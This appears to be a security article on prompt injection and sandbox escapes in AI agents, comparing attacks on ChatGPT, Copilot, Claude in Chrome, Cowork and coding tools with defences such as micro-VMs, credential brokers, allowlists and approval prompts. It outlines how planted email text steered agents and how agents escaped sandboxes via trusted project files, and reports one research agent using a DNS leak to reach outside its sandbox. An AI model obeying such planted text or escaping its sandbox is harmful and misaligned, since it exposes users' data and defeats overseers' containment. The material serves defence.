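People install these agents to read mail, run code on web pages and share files in accounts where the user is logged in. Zenity's attack on Claude used only those abilities, so the argument that the behaviour is intended has some merit. But the user had asked for a summary of recent emails and did not intend to let a stranger edit their files. Closing the report left users with the same risk.

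Michael Bargury, Zenity's co-founder, says a patch cannot fix the problem. Browsers normally stop one website from reading another's data, a rule known as the same-origin policy. An agent that reads a message on one site and then acts on another can carry data and instructions between them despite this rule. Trail of Bits recommends extending the same-origin policy to agents. This could have limited the spread from Gmail to Drive and Slack, but the first theft took place entirely within Gmail, where the malicious email and the private mail were on the same site.

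Zenity's Stav Cohen advises people not to log in to their main mailbox with an AI browser. The same caution makes sense for connectors, but a mail assistant needs access to mail to work. A compromise is to use a separate address for password resets and login codes and never connect it to an agent. An attacker could then still read the user's correspondence, but would find it much harder to take over other accounts.

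### Where the access was and what failed

| | ChatGPT | Microsoft 365 Copilot | Claude in Chrome |
|---|---|---|---|
| What gave access to mail | Connector token kept by OpenAI | The victim's permissions, used by Copilot outside the container | Session cookies in the user's browser |
| What the attacker's code could reach directly | Its container and the package server | Uploaded documents, then the host and the internet | Pages where the user was logged in |
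| How the attacker obtained mail | By steering ChatGPT | By steering Copilot | By steering Claude to run code in the page |
| Boundary that failed | Between different accounts' containers | Between the container and the host | Between an email's text and the user's request |

The last failure in the table, treating planted text as instructions, also occurred in ChatGPT and Copilot. OpenAI and Microsoft repaired only the route by which the data left, which was possible because each had a specific faulty service to remove or correct. Anthropic had no equivalent service, because its browser extension needs internet access and the user's sessions to work.

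Stronger isolation might not have helped in either case. Lahav sent requests to a service on the host rather than attacking the kernel, and a micro-VM that could reach the same service might have been just as exposed. In ChatGPT's case nobody escaped a container, and isolating each container more strongly would have changed nothing while both could write to the same server.

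## Autumn 2026: stronger isolation and secrets kept outside the container

Developers have two main ways to limit what hostile code can do in an agent environment. They can strengthen the boundary around the environment, so that the code cannot reach the host or other users' data. Or they can keep passwords and keys outside the environment, on the assumption that the code will read everything inside it. Both approaches had advanced by autumn 2026, and researchers had found weaknesses in both.

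### What a micro-VM adds

A micro-VM has its own kernel, so code that takes over that kernel still has not reached the host or other users' data. This matters most to a provider that runs thousands of strangers' agents on shared machines, but also to someone who runs an agent on a laptop that holds their documents and logged-in browser sessions.

A virtual machine also lets the operator enforce rules that hostile code inside cannot change, even with root access. Anthropic lists six mechanisms that isolate the code run on a user's computer by Cowork, its agent for office work. Two of them operate outside the virtual machine's kernel, so they should still work if an attacker gains root inside the virtual machine.

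This protection has drawbacks. Cowork's first version ran the whole agent inside the virtual machine, so Cowork could not respond at all if the machine failed to start. Anthropic therefore moved the controlling program to the host and left only code execution inside. It also moved local tool servers out, partly because some need to work with other programs on the host. Anthropic says that moving the controlling program had little effect on security, since the virtual machine still restricts the code Claude runs. But the virtual machine no longer protects the user from a malicious tool server, which runs on the host like any other installed program.

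A micro-VM also does not protect its contents from code running inside it, so hostile code can read a repository token there as easily as in a container.

### Files that programs on the host trust

Hostile code can reach the host without breaking the boundary if a program there trusts files the agent can write. In July 2026 the security company Pillar published seven ways past the sandboxes of four coding tools: Cursor, OpenAI's Codex, and Google's Gemini CLI and Antigravity. These sandboxes generally let the agent change files in the project folder and protect the rest of the computer. But project files often control what other programs do (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026, *The Week of Sandbox Escapes*).

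In one attack on Cursor, the sandboxed agent altered the project's own copy of the Python interpreter, the program that runs Python code. Many projects keep such a copy in the project folder, and the sandbox rules allowed the agent to change it. Cursor's Python extension, which works outside the sandbox, later started the altered interpreter while looking for available versions, and this ran the attacker's code on the host. In other attacks, the agent wrote settings that caused the editor or the version-control program Git to run a command.

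Three of the findings did not depend on altered project files:

- Codex treated a Git command as safe because of its name, although some of its options have dangerous side effects.
- Codex, Cursor and Gemini CLI let agents contact Docker's control service, which runs outside the sandbox with high privileges and could do work that the agent itself was not allowed to do.
- Antigravity's sandbox on Macs permitted everything except a list of forbidden operations, and the list was incomplete.

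Pillar lists five of the seven findings as fixed. OpenAI paid a reward for the Git flaw in Codex. Google downgraded the two reports on Antigravity because an attacker would need to deceive the user or persuade them to trust a malicious project. The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them* says Google then "moved on". Developers routinely open strangers' projects, so the condition Google cited is a weak barrier.

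Claude Code had a related fault. It read a project's settings before asking whether the user trusted the folder, so a command in those settings could run before the user had agreed. Anthropic fixed this by making Claude Code wait for the user's answer before reading the settings.

A micro-VM that shares the project folder with the host would not stop the attacks that used project files, because programs on the host would still read the altered files. Cohen and colleagues recommend asking the user before an agent creates or changes a file that can start a program and, where possible, running such programs under the same restrictions as the agent. Pillar has a commercial interest because it sells a product that monitors these handoffs, but the fixes show that the problem was real.

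### Attacks on Cowork's virtual machine

The security company Armadin examined Cowork on Windows. SiliconANGLE's *Armadin details full sandbox escape in Claude Cowork but Anthropic disputes risk* (2026) describes a Windows service that passes commands to Cowork's virtual machine and accepts them only from programs signed by Anthropic. Armadin placed a malicious library where Anthropic's signed program would load it, so Armadin's code ran inside a program the service trusted.

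The service did not check two of the settings in the requests it received. One allowed Armadin to run commands as root in the virtual machine, and the other switched off the network allowlist. Armadin used both to escape from the inner sandbox into the virtual machine and send the machine's password file to an outside server.

Armadin reported this on 20 March 2026. Four days later Anthropic replied that it did not qualify as a security issue, because the attacker must already be running code on the host. That is reasonable as far as the user's data is concerned, since someone who can run code on the Windows computer can usually read the user's files and browser profile directly and gains little by entering the virtual machine. Because Armadin's attack started on the host, it also does not show that code inside the virtual machine could get out.

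The attack could still help an intruder hide inside the virtual machine, because security software on the host cannot inspect it, as Anthropic acknowledges. Armadin advises companies that do not need Cowork to uninstall Claude Desktop, the application that includes it.

Anthropic's objection does not apply to SharedRoot, an attack on Cowork for the Mac that Accomplish AI disclosed on 23 July. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Cowork could escape its local VM and read credentials*, the researchers started inside the virtual machine and used a flaw in its Linux kernel to become root. They could read files across the Mac, including cloud credentials and keys for logging in to other machines, because the virtual machine had read and write access to the Mac's file system. In May, Anthropic had written that only the user's chosen workspace and Claude's settings folder were visible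 inside the virtual machine. Accomplish AI estimated that about 500,000 people had been exposed before the problem was addressed. The separate kernel did not protect them because an attacker who took it over could reach everything the host had shared.

Cowork now runs in the cloud by default. Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview* explains that each session gets a temporary sandbox on Anthropic's servers, and that all its traffic passes through a proxy the sandbox cannot change. If Claude needs a local file, the request goes through the desktop application, which allows access only to folders the user has connected. Cloud sessions keep the code off the user's computer, but Anthropic's servers process any local files that Claude opens. Some existing desktop installations still run sessions locally.

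### Moving the keys out

Hostile code cannot copy a key that is not in the container, however the code got there and whatever it does to the kernel. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes how the company came to keep credentials out of the container in its service for running long tasks. At first, one container held the controlling program, the credentials and the code Claude wrote. A prompt injection only had to get Claude to read its own environment. An attacker could then use the tokens found there to start new, unrestricted sessions and give them work.

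Anthropic considered giving the tokens narrower permissions, but that would have meant guessing what an increasingly capable model could not do with a limited token. Instead, it moved the controlling program out of the container and put the tokens where Claude's code could not reach them. When Claude uses a connected service, a proxy fetches the user's token from a credential vault and makes the call. The change also cut the median wait for the first part of a response by about 60%, because Claude could start answering without waiting for a container.

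OpenAI's *Sandbox security* warns that storing keys in a vault is not enough if the operator then copies them into the container. OpenAI recommends a credential broker instead.

### One request through a credential broker

OpenAI gives an example in its developer documentation, in which an agent uses a GitHub token to look up the owner's account details:

1. The developer stores the token in a vault, names the environment variable that will represent it, and permits its use only with GitHub's API address.
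2. When the session starts, the sandbox receives the variable, but it contains a placeholder instead of the token.
3. Code in the sandbox writes a request to GitHub and puts the placeholder in the header, the part of a web request where a token normally goes.
4. The sandbox's network rules confirm that it may connect to that address.
5. A proxy outside the sandbox confirms that the token may go there and replaces the placeholder with it.
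6. GitHub accepts the token and returns the account details to the sandbox.

Code that prints the variable outputs only the placeholder. An attacker who copies the placeholder to another computer gains nothing, because the proxy that exchanges it for the token is not there. If the code sends the placeholder to another website, the proxy does not insert the token.

A developer has to set both the network rules and the token's own list of addresses, because the list protects only the token. OpenAI's hosted sandboxes can connect to any site by default, so the contents of the repository in this example could be sent elsewhere even if the token stayed safe. By contrast, OpenAI says the hosted containers for its shell tool, which also runs code, have no outside connection until an administrator sets an allowlist and the developer's request includes a network policy.

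Anthropic offers a similar arrangement, described in its *Authenticate with vaults*. A developer can limit each key to named sites, as Anthropic strongly recommends, or let the proxy insert it in requests to any site. Allowing any site defeats much of the purpose, because an attacker's code could send a request containing the placeholder to the attacker's own server, and the proxy would insert the real key. Docker's *Credentials* describes the same method for agents on a developer's own computer, where the sandbox holds only a dummy value such as "proxy-managed".

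Placeholders do not work for some credentials. AWS, for example, requires a program to sign each request with its secret key, and a program that has only the placeholder produces an invalid signature. For such tasks, OpenAI suggests that the developer's own application keep the key and offer the agent a specific operation. This takes more work than using a broker, but it limits the agent to what the developer has provided for.

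### What a broker leaves open

Even with a broker, hostile code can send any request the broker permits, and the service will treat it as the owner's. For example, clawk, a program that runs coding agents in micro-VMs, keeps the developer's login keys outside the VM but still lets the agent publish code to GitHub. Its users are therefore told to "treat anything the agent can read as something it could publish".

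The code also receives the replies to its requests. If it uses a mail service through a broker, it gets the messages in readable form, including any password reset links. Replies can also contain new credentials. Anthropic warns that its proxy replaces placeholders only in outgoing requests, so if a program exchanges a stored secret for a temporary token, that token arrives in the sandbox unprotected. Docker's proxy normally masks tokens returned during login, but a documented setting passes the real ones into the sandbox.

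Session cookies create the same problem. A website sends them in its reply when the user logs in, so a broker that changes only outgoing requests does not keep them out of a browser in the container.

Developers can also configure a broker too loosely. Anthropic's proxy can insert a key in a request's header, its body or both. The body carries the content, such as the text of a note the agent is saving. If the proxy replaces placeholders there, the code could save the placeholder in a note and later read back the real key. Anthropic calls the header-only setting narrower and explains that the body is more exposed, but the default is both.

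An attacker can also look for flaws in the broker. The broker has to read requests written by hostile code and may hold keys for many services, so a single flaw can expose more than the theft of a single environment variable would.

### Tracekit Box

*Tracekit Box* (Ghosh, 2026), a free, open-source program from Cygnux Labs, combines a micro-VM with a credential broker. It gives each job its own Firecracker micro-VM without a network card. The VM can exchange data only with a program on the host, over a direct channel. That program passes on commands, web connections and the agent's finished work. Before passing on each one, it requests a decision from a separate program, the signer. The signer also keeps a signed record that others can check later for changes.

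The VM cannot make DNS lookups. The host looks up a site's address only after checking that the agent is allowed to contact the site, which prevents the kind of DNS leak found in ChatGPT's and AWS's sandboxes. Ghosh notes that a model may also use such a leak without being told to. OpenAI disclosed in September 2026 that one of its research agents had done this during training, using DNS to contact a chatbot outside its sandbox.

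If the agent tries to reach a site not on the allowlist, the connection waits up to two minutes for a person on the host to approve it. The host always refuses connections to private networks and cloud metadata services, even if the allowlist permits them.

Tracekit Box handles secrets as in OpenAI's example, with some additions. Each secret has one permitted header and a list of exact sites. In traffic it can read, the proxy blocks the secret anywhere else, even in several encoded forms, and removes it from replies. Tracekit Box also doesn't copy the project's credential files into the VM.

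The agent's changes come back as a patch, a list of proposed edits. The signer decides on every file before Tracekit Box writes any of them to the real project. Files that can start programs on the host need the user's explicit consent. This addresses the problem Pillar found, but only for files on a fixed list. The published list covers the kind of editor task file used against Antigravity, but not the hook settings or Python interpreters used against Cursor. A person who reads the patch could still notice them.

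In a test on 26 October 2026, Tracekit Box passed all 13 scripted end-to-end checks in 28.5 seconds. The checks confirmed, for example, that the VM had no network card, that it could not reach the metadata service, and that a test server received the real secret while the VM saw only the placeholder. Each check tried one representative case.

Ghosh also used fuzzing, which feeds a program large numbers of unusual inputs to find mistakes, and fixed all nine flaws it uncovered. The most serious was in the broker, the software written to protect keys. A request could pass the proxy's check while naming a different site. The proxy would then add the real secret, and a server that forwarded the request to the named site could have handed the secret over. The record would have shown only the permitted site. Another flaw in the broker could have let the VM see a secret if a website repeated it in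 an unusual reply.

Ghosh acknowledges several limits. Nobody has yet told a capable agent inside Tracekit Box to escape, or measured the slowdown its checks cause. The current version runs Firecracker without its "jailer", an extra layer that would confine an attacker who broke out of the VM. Tracekit Box controls which sites the agent contacts but not what it sends them, and it does not record what programs do inside the VM unless they try to send something out. One of its ready-made allowlists includes a server for the programming language Go that fetches software from other sites on request. Hostile code could use that server to pass data to an attacker, much as AIR did with a permitted server in Vercel's sandbox.

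The paper's comparison with other products is slightly unfair. It marks agent sandboxes, including NVIDIA's OpenShell, as failing to keep keys outside the sandbox. But NVIDIA says OpenShell adds the model key at its gateway, so at least that key never enters the sandbox.

### Narrower permissions and separate accounts

A broker lets hostile code use an account, so the account's permissions matter. A token that can only read one repository cannot publish anything, whether the attacker has copied it or is using it through a proxy. Most services enforce such limits themselves, so the limits still apply if the broker fails.

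OpenAI restricts a key that has to stay inside the sandbox. Developers who run an agent's sandbox on their own machines must give it a key for connecting to OpenAI, and the agent's code can read that key. The key can only connect environments, and OpenAI tells developers to keep their more powerful application key elsewhere. In Cowork's cloud sessions, the sandbox holds only tokens that belong to that session and expire within hours, according to Anthropic.

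Short-lived access also needs a reliable way to end it. If a developer replaces a key in Anthropic's vault, running sessions pick up the new one, whereas OpenAI's vault requires a new session. OpenAI also warns that deleting a key from the vault doesn't cancel it with the service that issued it or stop a running session. A developer who suspects misuse therefore has to stop the session and revoke the key with the issuing service, such as GitHub.

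Giving the agent its own accounts also limits the damage. An agent with its own GitHub account can reach only the projects that people have shared with it, and the logs show which changes it made. With its own mail address, it sees only what people send or forward to it, so it cannot search the owner's old mail for a password reset link. A separate address suits an agent that handles bookings or support requests, but not one that sorts the owner's inbox. Anthropic considers it an open question whether an agent should have its own identity or inherit the user's permissions, and suggests that the answer may be a mixture of the two.

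### A browser kept apart from the code

Running the browser on another machine protects its cookies from code in the agent's container. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* describes how agents can control browsers provided by two companies, Browserbase and KERNEL. The sandbox contains a placeholder for the company's key and a small program that sends instructions to the browser.

Hostile code in the sandbox could try to use the same program and placeholder to open the user's accounts. If the browser service lets clients export cookies, the separation achieves little. A safer service would let the agent open pages and click buttons but never return a cookie or a saved password. Even then, the code could read private pages through the browser, as Rehberger did with Operator, unless another check blocked it.

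Cowork's cloud sessions can reach the browser on a user's device only through the desktop application, which must be online. Cowork checks each local action against the user's permissions before it runs. These checks work best if they distinguish between websites, because permission to use the browser may otherwise include access to the user's bank.

### Approval of outgoing messages

An approval step can stop a theft that every other control would allow, such as emailing data from the user's own account to an attacker. But Anthropic found that Claude Code's users accepted about 93% of permission prompts and paid less attention to each one as the number grew. Adding a sandbox reduced prompts by 84%, because commands inside it could run without approval.

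This is a good reason to combine the two approaches. Strong isolation makes it safe to skip questions about harmless work, so the user gets fewer, more important ones. For an assistant, those would be about sending a message, sharing a file or publishing code.

The approval request has to come from software outside the container and show the message's actual recipient and text. If the agent writes the request, injected instructions can influence how it describes the message, as they influenced the plan Claude showed users in Zenity's attack. The request also has to show attachments, since a stolen file can be attached to a message with harmless text.

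### One assistant under five arrangements

Suppose a freelancer has an assistant that answers mail, maintains a code project and uses a few websites. At first it runs in a plain container, with mailbox and repository tokens in environment variables and a browser logged in to the websites. The assistant then installs a malicious package, and the attacker's code runs in the same container as the tokens and the logged-in browser.

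The table shows what that code can do. Each row after the micro-VM adds one control to those in the row above. The table assumes the controls work as intended, the allowlist also covers name lookups, and permitted servers do not pass data on.

| Arrangement | Can it read the secrets? | Can it use the accounts? | Can it send data out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain container | Yes: both tokens and the browser's cookies | Yes, and the attacker can use them from another computer | Yes, to any address |
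| Micro-VM | Yes, the same secrets | Yes, in the same ways | Yes, to any address |
| Allowlist added | Yes, the same secrets | Yes, and from another computer if the secrets get out | Only through permitted services, for example by email |
| Broker added | Not the tokens, but still the cookies | Yes, through the broker and the browser | Only through permitted services |
| Separate browser and approvals added | No | It can read mail and code, but other actions need approval | Only in something the user approves |

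The micro-VM doesn't change the results in the table because the table covers only what the freelancer put inside the VM. It could do much to protect the other files on the freelancer's computer, provided that they are not shared with the VM.

The allowlist has to include the mail service, and a token fits in an email. An attacker can therefore have the code email both tokens out, then use the accounts from elsewhere. This means an allowlist protects this assistant less than it would protect a program that only downloads software.

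The broker prevents the attacker from keeping access to the mailbox and repository after the freelancer deletes the environment. But while the malicious code is running, it can search the mailbox through the broker and email a contract to the attacker. It might also publish the contract to the attacker's own repository, using a token hidden in the malicious package. A broker that only replaces placeholders would not stop the contract from being published, because the request already contains a working token. The broker also has to reject credentials it did not supply, as Anthropic's proxy for Cowork does with requests to Anthropic's own API.

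The last row holds only if direct requests from the micro-VM cannot send mail or publish code, whatever token they carry. Those actions, and anything done in the browser, must go through tools outside the micro-VM that show the freelancer what is about to happen. Code running inside can still read incoming mail, including login codes for other accounts, but the attacker needs someone to approve sending those codes out before they expire. A freelancer who approves forty messages a day without reading them could do so by accident.
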